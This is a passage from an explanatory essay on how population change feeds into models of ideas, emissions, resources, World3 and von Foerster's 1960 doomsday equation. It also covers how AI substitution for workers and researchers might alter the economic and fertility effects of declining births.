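New evidence also raises doubts about β. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of all American firms over 45 years. It finds that firms obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady. The growth that patents don't explain has declined. If something other than research is holding back productivity, estimates of β that compare researchers with growth are too high, and the Empty Planet limit is too low. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can divide one discovery among several patents.

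Every estimate also comes from a period when the population was growing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that fertility below replacement worldwide "has never happened before in our history as a species" (quoted in Pethokoukis 2026). Researchers in a shrinking population might waste less effort on duplicated work, or small fields might lose the few experts who keep them going. The data so far can't show which effect would be larger.

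This uncertainty matters more in longer scenarios. If ideas grow by 1 per cent a year today and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, income per person after 50 years is about 4 per cent lower than with a constant population when β is 3, and 10 per cent lower when β is zero. After 300 years, it is 27 per cent lower when β is 3 and 87 per cent lower when β is zero.

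## How population affects resources and climate

A smaller population finds fewer ideas, but it also burns less fuel and needs less land. The formula for emissions in the opening section works for any resource:

resource use = population × use per person

If each person emits 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, close to today's world average, having 2 billion fewer people reduces emissions by 10 billion tonnes a year. If each person emits 0.5 tonnes, the reduction is only 1 billion tonnes. A modeller who holds that figure at today's level through 2150 will overstate the reduction tenfold if emissions per person have fallen by 90 per cent by then.

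Emissions per person also differ between countries. Population Connection puts them at close to 15 tons a year for the average American or Australian, nearly twice the Chinese figure and over seven times the Indian one. At those rates, 100 million fewer Americans would reduce emissions by about 1.5 billion tons a year, and 100 million fewer Indians would reduce them by about 0.2 billion. Callegari and Stoknes (2023) argue that consumption by the richest tenth of the world's people is a bigger obstacle to sustainable development than population growth.

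The same formula gives a rough idea of how faster fertility decline would affect energy demand. In *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that world energy use will peak at 717 exajoules in 2035 and fall to 672 by 2060. The UN expects 10 billion people in 2060, so that is about 67 gigajoules per person. In the UN's low scenario, the population would be about 8.9 billion. At the same energy use per person, demand would be about 600 exajoules, or 11 per cent lower.

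The real difference would probably be smaller. Nearly all the people missing in 2060 would be under 35, and many would be children, who use less energy than working adults. Wood Mackenzie also expects firms that are short of workers to automate more, which would raise demand for electricity.

### Why fewer births hardly change warming

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a century or more, so warming depends on the total that people have ever emitted. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More*, derive a simple formula for the part of that total still to come. If emissions per person fall at a rate d and the population grows at a rate g, then

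future emissions = this year's emissions ÷ (d − g)

If the population is constant and emissions per person fall by 2 per cent a year, the world will emit another 50 years' worth of today's emissions (1 ÷ 0.02), on top of the roughly 45 years' worth it has already emitted. The table compares a constant population with one that shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year, which is roughly what a world fertility rate of 1.9 would produce.

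| Yearly fall in emissions per person | Future emissions if population shrinks (years' worth of today's) | Future emissions if population is constant | Increase in total emissions, past and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | no limit | no limit |
| 1% | 83 | 100 | 13% |
| 2% | 45 | 50 | 5% |
| 4% | 24 | 25 | 2% |

Population growth makes a large difference if emissions per person never fall, but very little if they fall even moderately fast. American emissions per person fell by more than 2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2020. The constant population takes 50 years to become 10 per cent larger than the shrinking one. By then, if emissions per person fall by 2 per cent a year, each person emits about a third as much as today.

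For more realistic figures, Budolfson and colleagues used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's climate-economy model. In DICE, workers, capital and technology produce output, output causes emissions, accumulated emissions raise the temperature, and higher temperatures destroy part of the output. They changed the model so that ideas grow faster when there are more workers, with β at 3.1. They also stopped counting children and retired people as workers, and made emissions from clearing land rise in proportion to population.

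They then compared two population paths. In the first, population follows the UN's 2022 projection until 2100, after which the world's fertility rate converges to 1.66. In the second, fertility jumps immediately to replacement level in every country below it, and the world's population eventually settles at about 13.5 billion. No government has achieved anything like this, so the comparison gives an upper limit on what higher fertility could do to the climate. Even so, the second population is only 17 per cent larger in 2100, though by 2200 it is 90 per cent larger, a difference of more than 6 billion people.

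Under current climate policies, warming reaches 4.17°C by 2200 with the shrinking population and 4.25°C with the stable one. The model assumes that damage rises roughly with the square of warming, so the extra 0.08°C increases damage by less than 4 per cent. If climate damage cost a tenth of world output, the increase would cost about another 0.4 per cent of output. The stable population's productivity is about 3 per cent higher by 2100 and more than 10 per cent higher by 2200. Its people are therefore richer in the long run, but poorer for the first few decades because the extra children are too young to work.

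The temperature gap depends on how quickly emissions fall. If the world only just passes 2°C by 2100, emissions reach zero before the populations differ much, and the gap nearly disappears. In the most pessimistic case, warming by 2200 is 5.89°C with the shrinking population and 6.36°C with the stable one. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, puts this gap at a third of a degree, somewhat less than the 0.47°C in the paper he co-wrote. By the square rule, a gap of 0.47°C means about 17 per cent more damage. If damage already cost a fifth of output, the increase would be 3.4 per cent of output, still less than the gain in productivity.

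Budolfson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 192 combinations of assumptions, including some in which a degree of warming cuts economic growth by a percentage point a year. People in the larger population were richer in the long run under every combination. In a version with 11 regions, the extra births happened mostly in countries with high emissions, such as China, and warming reached 4.29°C instead of 4.25°C.

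The finding about temperature is more secure than the finding about income because it depends mostly on how slowly populations change, while the income finding also depends on contested estimates of how many more ideas a larger population finds. Both paths use the same emissions per unit of output. Budolfson and colleagues think this is cautious, because a larger population might develop clean energy sooner. But greater demand for energy could keep old coal plants running longer.

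Other economists have found much larger effects. Gregory Casey and Oded Galor estimated in 2017 that lower fertility could cut annual emissions by 35 per cent by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues reply that even a cut of this size could matter little, because annual emissions by then may be small compared with the emissions already in the atmosphere. They also criticise a study by Reyer Gerlagh and two co-authors for comparing populations of 8 and 12 billion in 2060, a much wider gap than the UN's 95 per cent range of 9.7 to 10.7 billion.

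They accept that population would have mattered much more to the climate half a century ago. A birth avoided in 1960 prevented decades of emissions at a time when emissions per person were not falling. So an estimate of how much births affect warming that was right for 1960 would be badly wrong for 2030.

#### Removing carbon dioxide

A larger population could end up with a cooler planet if people learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. The amount to remove depends on past emissions, so the cost per person is lower when more people share it. If removing 500 billion tonnes cost $100 a tonne, the $50 trillion total would come to $5,000 each for 10 billion people or $10,000 each for 5 billion.

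The larger population also starts with more carbon dioxide to remove. If it has emitted an extra 100 billion tonnes and removes 2 billion tonnes a year more than the smaller population would, its total emissions, net of removals, match the smaller population's after 50 years and are lower from then on. When Budolfson and colleagues allow removals to exceed emissions in DICE after 2150, the temperatures with the larger and smaller populations are equal about 60 years later. This could happen in the 2200s, but it depends on technology nobody has yet used at that scale. The simulation assumes the same carbon price in both populations, so the result also depends on people then being willing to pay for the removal.

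### Land, food and wildlife

The timing argument works because emissions per person can fall to zero. But people will need some farmland while they grow food on land, so a smaller population could leave more room for nature for as long as it stayed smaller. Budolfson and colleagues say their main analysis does not address biodiversity, animals or other kinds of pollution.

The Overpopulation Project, a research group that welcomes population decline, has republished Gay's newspaper column *A shrinking population might actually be a good thing*, which lists other benefits. Gay argues that a smaller population would have more farmland per person, less urban sprawl, higher wages and shorter commutes, and would spend less on new roads, schools and houses. The saving on roads and houses is real, but it is largely the same gain as in the Solow example, where a shrinking workforce needs less investment,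 so it should not be counted twice.

The strongest evidence that population growth strains resources concerns poor countries. Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*, divided the world into about 237,000 small squares of land. By comparing where people live within each country with the local climate, terrain, crops and access to water, they estimated how well each square supports people, and how climate change would alter this by 2100. In their model, if capital grows in line with output,

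output per person is proportional to (land adjusted for quality ÷ population)^(1/3)

The exponent comes from assuming that natural resources account for a quarter of all income. Doubling the population therefore lowers output per person by 21 per cent. The UN expects Tanzania's population to grow about sixfold between 2010 and 2100, which would lower output per person by 46 per cent. Climate change would lower it by 19 per cent, even in the most extreme of the standard scenarios.

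The table shows the combined effect of population and climate on India's output per person in 2100, compared with a world in which neither had changed since 2010. The effect of technical progress would be additional.

| Change in India's population, 2010–2100 | Mildest climate scenario | Most extreme climate scenario |
|---|---|---|
| −28% (bottom of the UN's 95% range) | +8% | −2% |
| +17% (median) | −11% | −18% |
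| +77% (top of the range) | −23% | −30% |

Henderson and colleagues estimate that India's income changes by about 30 percentage points between population projections and by no more than 10 between climate scenarios. They leave out sea-level rise and most extreme weather, so they probably understate climate damage. They also warn against concluding that climate change matters less. Most of the emissions that will harm poor countries come from elsewhere, and slowing population growth might raise average income but leave fewer people to enjoy it.

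Population growth also exposes more people to harm from climate change. According to the Population Institute's *An Updated Look at Population and the Environment* (2026), the 80 countries most vulnerable to climate change are growing by 1.8 per cent a year on average, about twice the world rate. At that rate, a population doubles in 39 years.

#### How much natural resources are worth

Kuruc replies that natural resources matter little to living standards in a modern economy. As in his work with Eden, he points to the small share of world income that goes to resource owners, and he adds that their share in the United States is less than 1 per cent. He estimates that a world population 1 per cent smaller would raise income per person by only 0.05 per cent by leaving more resources for each person. At that rate, halving the population would raise income per person by 3.5 per cent, compared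 with 26 per cent using Henderson and colleagues' exponent.

The two estimates apply to different places. Henderson and colleagues say that a resource share of a quarter is probably too high for wealthy countries but reasonable for poor ones, where many people farm. A poor country also bears all the harm from its own crowding but gets most of the ideas it uses from abroad.

But the calculation assumes that natural resources will provide a quarter of Tanzania's income until 2100, and countries rely less on land as they industrialise. If that share fell to a tenth by then, the loss from population growth in the same model would be about 23 per cent instead of 46. The result therefore depends as much on whether Tanzania industrialises as on whether its fertility falls.

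#### Rules or numbers

Kuruc also doubts that fewer people would do less damage to nature. Small bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, and large populations have cleaned up their air and water when governments required it. He concludes that rules protect resources whatever the size of the population. Population Connection's *Population collapse* objects that successes such as the repair of the ozone layer had simple, cheap solutions, because industry could replace a few harmful substances with less damaging ones. Clearing forest for farmland has no such easy substitute.

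Still, the two factors work together. If the sea can sustain a catch of 100 million tonnes of fish a year, 10 billion people can have 10 kilograms each and 5 billion can have 20. Kuruc accepts that a smaller population might therefore agree on a fishing limit more easily. He thinks other effects could outweigh this, because older voters worry less about the environment and a sea wall costs the same however many taxpayers share the bill. He calls this part of his argument speculative.

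Japan's shrinking countryside offers early evidence that population decline does not automatically benefit nature. An opinion article in Mises Wire, drawing on work by the researcher Peter Matanle, reports that when people left rural areas, traditional land management that had supported many species often disappeared too, and nature did not recover by itself. But this evidence comes from one country with a long history of careful farming, and a tropical forest might respond differently.

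### Population as an input to climate models

In most climate-economy models, population is exogenous. DICE, for example, comes with a single path for world population that the rest of the model can't change. Even Budolfson and colleagues, who let population affect ideas and emissions, don't let income or temperature affect births or deaths.

Two sets of population inputs are in common use. The first is the Wittgenstein Centre's projections for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The second is a set of thousands of simulated futures for population, income and emissions from Resources for the Future, an American research institute.

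In the pathway that Henderson and colleagues pair with the most warming, 7.35 billion people are alive in 2100, fewer than today, but world output is about $1,000 trillion. The pathway they pair with the least warming has 6.87 billion people and a little over half as much output. Population therefore explains little of the difference in emissions between the two pathways. In the Resources for the Future simulations, the average population in 2100 is 10.8 billion in both the low-emission and the high-emission futures.

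The choice of population path still affects policy advice. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues argue in *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development* that leading models may be too optimistic about population growth in poor countries and about how fast those countries will catch up economically. They find that the best climate policy depends on these assumptions about as much as on how much weight people give to future generations.

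Leaving out the effect of climate on deaths may be a small error this century. The Population Institute cites an estimate that climate change will cause 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. That is about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, too few to change a population projection noticeably. Leaving the effect out would be much harder to defend in a world that warmed by 6°C. A few newer models let births respond to the price of food and the cost of schooling.

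### World3

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) describes World3, the best-known computer model with feedback in both directions. The team built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. The model links population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources such as oil and metals.

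In World3, people want fewer children as industrial output per person rises. They also have fewer when life expectancy rises, because parents no longer expect to lose some of their children. Life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. Resources affect deaths indirectly, because as the easiest deposits run out, industry must use more of its machines for mining and drilling, which leaves fewer to make other things.

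This can end growth. Suppose industry produces 100 units a year. It uses 5 to extract resources and 25 to replace worn-out machines, and the other 70 go to farms, hospitals and consumers. If extraction later takes 40 units and farms, hospitals and consumers still need 70, nothing is left to replace the machines. Output then falls every year, leaving farms with less fertiliser and hospitals with fewer supplies.

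The blog post *Limits to Growth Update* reports that food and industrial output per person peak in the 2020s in the model's standard run, which continues the relationships of the twentieth century. Population keeps growing for some time because so many people are young, then falls because the death rate rises. In the UN's projections, by contrast, population falls because couples have few children, even though people live longer than ever.

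When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources assumed in the model, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Another run in *The Limits to Growth* holds population constant after 1975 by setting births equal to deaths. Industrial output per person keeps growing exponentially, so the industrial system still collapses when resources run out. By the identity at the start of this section, a constant population whose use per person grows by 3 per cent a year uses more than four times as much after 50 years. The model reached a lasting balance only when both population and industrial capital stopped growing.

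#### Criticism and comparison with data

Economists have objected since the 1970s that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people recycle it, look for more or use aluminium instead. The low share of income that resource owners receive suggests that these responses have worked so far. World3 also averages the whole world, so it can't represent a food shortage in one region and plenty in another.

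In a more recent criticism of the choice of scenarios, *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the model's structure makes every path based on continued growth end in collapse, whether the economy is capitalist or socialist. If so, the collapse follows from the assumptions, and the computer runs are not independent evidence for it.

Several researchers have compared the model with events after 1972. Early comparisons by Graham Turner found that the data were closest to a scenario that ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth*, a 2021 study by Gaya Herrington, compared newer data with four scenarios. The closest matches were one with larger resources and one with rapid technical progress. Growth stops within a decade or so in both, but only the scenario with larger resources ends in a steep collapse. *Limits to Growth Update* describes a newer check, which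 concludes that the original analysis was right about the direction of the changes but that they will come later and more gradually.

These comparisons are weak tests of the model's main claim. While output is still rising, the scenarios look much like one another and like a simple extension of past growth, so data from before a predicted peak can't show whether the peak will happen. A forecast should lose some credibility if its predicted peak keeps moving later, although a delay of a decade or two would be a small error over a century.

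*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) extends World3 by adding the growth of AI and data centres to the variables for pollution, and finds that the results change in the expected direction. This shows that the model can include computing, but not that its predictions are accurate.

World3's treatment of births is also outdated. In the model, births rise again when people become poorer, as they do after industry collapses. When World3 was designed, high fertility and poverty went together almost everywhere, but fertility has since dropped in many countries that are still poor. A modern version would need a different equation for births, and its population would probably peak earlier and at a lower level. This change alone would not prevent the collapse in the model, because industry exhausts the resources even when the population is constant.

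## When machines can do the work of people

World3 was not the first model in which population growth ended in disaster. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in the journal *Science* that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026:

world population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone until people were "squeezed to death". Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

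| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The equation gives a population of 205 billion for the start of 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says it stopped working in the 1990s, more than thirty years after publication.

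### The loop between people and technology

Bacteria with unlimited food double at regular intervals. People can also invent, as Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains, so a larger population may grow faster. Von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth rate depend on the number of people, and the data gave an almost exactly proportional relationship:

growth rate = population ÷ 179 billion

With 3 billion people, the population grows by 1.7 per cent a year, and with 6 billion by 3.4 per cent. If N is the population and K is 179 billion, then

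dN/dt = N² ÷ K, which is the same as d(1/N)/dt = −1 ÷ K

So 1/N falls in a straight line, and N becomes infinite on the date 1/N reaches zero. The population doubles each time the years left until that date halve. Doubling takes 33 years from 1960 but only about five from 2016.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the mechanism behind the equation in his post *1960* (2019). He writes that for most of history people lived close to subsistence, and better farming led to more people instead of richer ones. More people made more inventions, which fed still more people. The equation therefore holds fixed both the effect of population on technology and the effect of technology on births.

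In the demographic transition, couples began having fewer children than they could afford to feed, and better technology raised incomes instead of births. Births would eventually have stopped rising with technology anyway, because women can have only so many children.

Alexander says population left the predicted path in 1961, which is too early. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, faster than the equation's rate at the time. The equation's growth rate overtook the real one only in the mid-1970s, and its population total overtook the real total about twenty years later. A modeller checking the equation against population totals would have had no warning until long after birth rates had started to fall.

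Von Foerster did not expect the disaster to happen. Time (1960) reported that he wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, and suggested heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The average family would have had to shrink to slightly more than two children. World fertility has since fallen to about that level, in most countries without such taxes.

### Buying researchers instead of raising them

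Alexander argues that machines could not replace the missing people in the loop because "tractors can't invent things". AI might be able to invent things. If a company can buy AI researchers, their discoveries raise output, and the extra output pays for more of them. Raising a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while a copy of an AI system needs only a computer to run on.

Researchers at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy developed this argument. David Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to thousands of years of world output and found that its projected output also reaches infinity within decades. Tom Davidson (2021) concluded that advanced AI could plausibly make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year this century, which would double it in less than three years. Estimates of ancient population and output are rough, so the long historical trend is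 weaker evidence than a smooth curve suggests.

As an example of the research AI can do, Jones (2025) described in a talk, *AI and Economic Growth*, giving a language model a problem about the best size for a population that had taken him a couple of hours at a whiteboard that morning. The model produced the right answer in five minutes, though it made mistakes on other problems. That was in late 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

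Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, call the effect of generative AI on innovation a crucial open question. An invention like the light bulb raises productivity while people adopt it, and then the effect on growth fades. An invention like the microscope can raise growth for longer, because it helps people make further discoveries.

Growth can still depend on the number of people even when AI does most of the research. Suppose each discovery takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 90 of them. Researchers can then make ten times as many discoveries. In Jones's formula for a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, with β at 3, the final gain in income rises from 59 per cent to 214 per cent. But growth still ends, and 10 per cent fewer researchers still make 10 per cent fewer discoveries. The number of researchers stops mattering only if AI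 takes over the last 10 hours too.

### How much output a missing worker costs

The same question arises for all kinds of work. Economists measure how easily machines can replace people with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is infinite if a machine worker can do everything a person can, and close to zero if every job needs both in fixed proportions. With equal weights on people and machines,

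effective labour = [½ × people^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × machines^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose a country has ten people and 90 machine workers, and then loses one of the people. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, effective labour falls from 100 to 99, a loss of 1 per cent. If σ is 0.5, effective labour equals 2 × people × machines ÷ (people + machines), so it falls from 18 to 16.4, a loss of about 9 per cent.

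The table shows how much effective labour falls when a country has 10 per cent fewer people and the same number of machine workers.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1 machine worker per person | 9 per person | 99 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 9.9% |

When there are few machine workers, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people hardly matters. As the number of machine workers grows, births matter less and less to output if the elasticity is above one, and more and more if it is below one. A scenario that holds the effect of births on output fixed could therefore overstate or understate it.

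The table also assumes that the number of machines doesn't depend on the size of the population. If a smaller population saves less and buys 10 per cent fewer machines, effective labour falls by 10 per cent in every row.

If machines are perfect substitutes for people, ten people have ten units of labour each, counting the machines' labour, and nine people have eleven. Income per person is then 10 per cent higher in the smaller population, provided everyone shares the machines' output. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the gain is only 1 per cent.

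Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites estimates between 0.4 and 1.3 for capital in general, and uses 2 for AI. The cited estimates describe machines that could do only some jobs, and σ should be higher if AI can do more of them.

### Growth when some tasks still need people

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but expects "weak links" (essential tasks that are hard to improve) to delay most of the gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the term with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were.

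The paper behind this view, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, gives a formula for what happens if machines do some tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts:

output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP from those tasks, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task but that one task is a poor substitute for another, with σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1 per cent. Automating all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would raise it by 19 per cent. If σ were 0.75, automating all cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

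They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Under the most cautious of the other assumptions about σ, the figure is 57 per cent. The researchers asked ChatGPT to find out which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call heroic. On either figure, a forecaster in 1950 who held the division of work between people and machines fixed would have missed most of the growth that followed.

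They simulate a future economy in which better machines produce more ideas, which in turn produce better machines. In one version, machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, and in the other, as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement relative to workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
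| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the faster version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Physical limits would stop this growth earlier, as they would have stopped the population growth that von Foerster projected.

#### When growth still depends on births

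Both versions assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year forever, although the UN expects world population to stop growing in the 2080s. The consequences depend on Φ, the percentage by which 1 per cent more output eventually raises income per person through better ideas and machines. Since total output grows because of both higher incomes and more people, steady long-run growth must satisfy

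income growth = Φ × (income growth + population growth)

which gives

income growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 per cent a year, incomes eventually grow by 19 per cent a year, though reaching that rate takes a very long time. Income growth is 1.9 per cent if population grows by 0.1 per cent, and zero if population is constant. If population shrinks, income growth also fades away, as in Jones's earlier work. Long-run growth is therefore extremely sensitive to births when feedback is strong but incomplete. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates even with a constant population, so the loop that broke in the twentieth century can run without extra people.

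These formulas apply when machines gradually take over almost every task. The result is simpler if some tasks can never be automated, or if none are left for people.

| Tasks only people can do | What limits output in the long run | Effect of 10% fewer people on total output |
|---|---|---|
| A few per cent, permanently | The number of people and their skills | About 10% lower |
| None | The number and quality of machines | None, if the machines are the same |

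In the slower version, incomes follow almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so economic data from this century might not show whether births will affect output next century.

Critics think that Jones and Tonetti overestimate the bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to happen earlier and so puts growth at 30 per cent or more by 2040. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), fits this account. Experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less because of disagreement about how fast AI would progress.

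### Does AI make low fertility irrelevant?

If machines can replace workers, researchers and carers, a smaller generation might not harm the economy. In *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) points out that newspapers warn both that AI will take all the jobs and that the country will run out of workers, though these can't both happen. He doubts both, and expects AI to raise productivity by less than the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 did.

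In the United States, modest productivity growth would make up for the projected loss of workers. InternetUA's *Замість масового безробіття — дефіцит кадрів* (2026) reports a projection by the demographer Steven Ruggles that the American workforce will shrink by 2.1 million, or 1.3 per cent, in the decade after 2030. An extra 0.13 percentage points of productivity growth a year would keep this from reducing total output. Coey quotes a gain of 4 per cent in output by 2040 as typical of cautious economists, and even that is about three times the percentage fall in the workforce. South Korea's workforce will shrink far more, so small gains would not be enough there.

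#### Where the workers are missing

A national total can hide shortages in particular jobs. *Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI and robots can most easily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Health care and farming employ many people and have older workforces, but are harder to automate. So a country could have too many bank staff and too few nurses at the same time, and Baker's two fears could each come true in a different industry.

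Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people are likely to keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Low fertility reduces the need for kindergarten teachers long before it reduces the need for night nurses.

#### When the machines arrive

A child born in 2027 will start work around 2050. If machines improve everywhere as they have in computing, by then they will do most of the work that child might have done. If they improve as they have in business as a whole, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 per cent above their previous trend, and an extra worker will matter about as much as one does today.

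Present employment figures can't show which path the world is on. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that any lasting effect of current AI models would probably take years to appear in the data, as the effects of earlier technologies did. So Baker's observation that AI has hardly affected employment yet is weak evidence about 2050.

The two possible mistakes also take different amounts of time to correct. A government that plans for a shortage of workers can change its plans within a few years if capable machines arrive. If it counts on machines that don't arrive, it needs more than twenty years to raise additional workers, although it can admit immigrants or increase the retirement age sooner.

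#### Who receives the income

Machines can replace the output of missing workers without replacing the taxes those workers would have paid towards pensions. Suppose GDP is 100, wages are 60 and pensions cost 9, which workers pay through a 15 per cent tax on wages. AI then raises GDP to 150 but cuts wages to 45. The same pensions now require a 20 per cent tax on wages, although their share of GDP has fallen from 9 to 6 per cent. The country can afford its pensions more easily than before, but only if it also taxes the owners of the machines, which is harder if they live abroad.

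Wages needn't fall, however. In Yango's model, 10 per cent more AI capital raises wages by 0.35 per cent and output by 1.4 per cent, so workers earn more but receive a smaller share of the total. AI might also become too cheap to earn a large share of income. Jones noted in his talk that payments for computers fell from about 3 to 2 per cent of American GDP over 25 years, even as computers spread, because their prices fell so fast. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share of income that goes to capital can rise to 100 per cent, stay near today's level or fall to zero. It falls to zero when a few tasks always need people, because those tasks become scarce. A smaller generation would then be well paid.

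#### People as more than workers

Even if births stop affecting GDP, they still determine how many people there are. A country with 10 per cent fewer children needs fewer schools whatever its machines can do, and later it has fewer voters, parents and neighbours. Total emissions and land use also depend on the number of people.

Many people also think a good life is valuable in itself. To them, if 1 billion people and their machines produced as much as 10 billion people would have, the world would still lose the value of the other 9 billion lives, which GDP doesn't measure. This is part of why Geruso and Spears worry about the far future. Others think only people who exist can be better or worse off. AI doesn't affect that disagreement, though it removes one practical reason for wanting more people.

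### How AI might change births

Standard population projections do not include any effect of AI on fertility. Yango's model is one of the few that let couples choose how many children to have in an economy with AI. In the model, better AI raises wages, which makes couples richer but also means they give up more income for each hour they spend on children.

A temporary 1 per cent improvement in AI raises output by 0.11 per cent and wages by 0.027 per cent. Fertility rises only marginally, because the income effect is just slightly stronger than the effect opposing it. If people and AI are closer substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above about 3, AI lowers wages and the rise in births fades away or reverses.

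The model is a poor guide to countries with low fertility because it assumes that each household's children form two new households, which doubles the workforce every generation. The shock it models is also small and temporary, whereas AI could cause large and permanent changes.

The simple formula for the number of children suggests why ownership might matter more than wages. Adding income from other sources gives

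children = [share of income spent on children × (his pay + her pay + other income)] ÷ [share of her working time each child takes × her pay]

Suppose a couple each earn 30,000 a year and devote 20 per cent of their income to children, counting the pay the mother gives up to care for them. If each child takes 20 per cent of her working hours, they have two children. If AI companies also pay them dividends of 30,000 a year, they have three, because they are richer and the mother gives up no more pay per hour than before. If AI instead doubles both partners' pay, they still have two. Robots that do housework and cut the time each child takes to 15 per cent of the mother's working hours would raise the number from two to 2.7. Some economists attribute part of the American baby boom to the time saved by washing machines and other appliances, but others dispute this.

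The formula leaves out food, housing and schooling, so it exaggerates these gains. It also predicts that a couple would still have two children if AI halved their wages, even though they might then be unable to pay the rent. Young people who are unsure whether their jobs will last may also put off having children.

AI could raise or lower the cost of education. If school results stopped mattering much for pay, parents could spend less on each child and might have more children. But if good jobs became rarer, parents might compete harder to get their children into them, as they do in Seoul, and have fewer children.

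Childlessness might also become more attractive. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that modern life has made it easier to go without children, machines that offer company, entertainment and care in old age would make it easier still. Cheap tutors and household robots would push birth rates up by making a third child easier to raise.

AI might also lengthen lives. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains from AI research might matter more for well-being than gains in output. In Yango's model, people who expect to live longer save more for retirement, work more and have fewer children. A shock to survival lowers fertility by about 0.2 per cent, far more than an AI shock of the same size raises it. If AI extended lives by decades, population could rise for a generation or two while births fell.

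## When it is reasonable to hold an effect fixed

To let every link between births and the rest of the world vary, a modeller would need dozens of estimates, many as weak as those for how AI might change fertility. Demographers and economists have argued for decades about how much of this detail improves a scenario.

### What a fixed effect makes possible

Holding other things fixed isolates one cause, as Weil did by comparing American projections that differ only in fertility.

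Holding an effect fixed also makes a scenario easy to check. In its 2020 forecast, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, IHME states that it kept each country's ratio of boys to girls at birth at its 2017 level through 2100. A reader who disagrees can work out how a different ratio would change the result. If a country has 110 newborn boys for every 100 girls, its replacement level is about 2.15 births per woman, and a return to the usual 105 would lower it to 2.1.

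The third reason is that including a poor estimate of an effect can make a scenario less accurate than leaving the effect out. Suppose its true size is b, and the available estimate is right on average but typically misses by s. Leaving the effect out gives an error of b, so the simpler model is more accurate whenever b is smaller than s.

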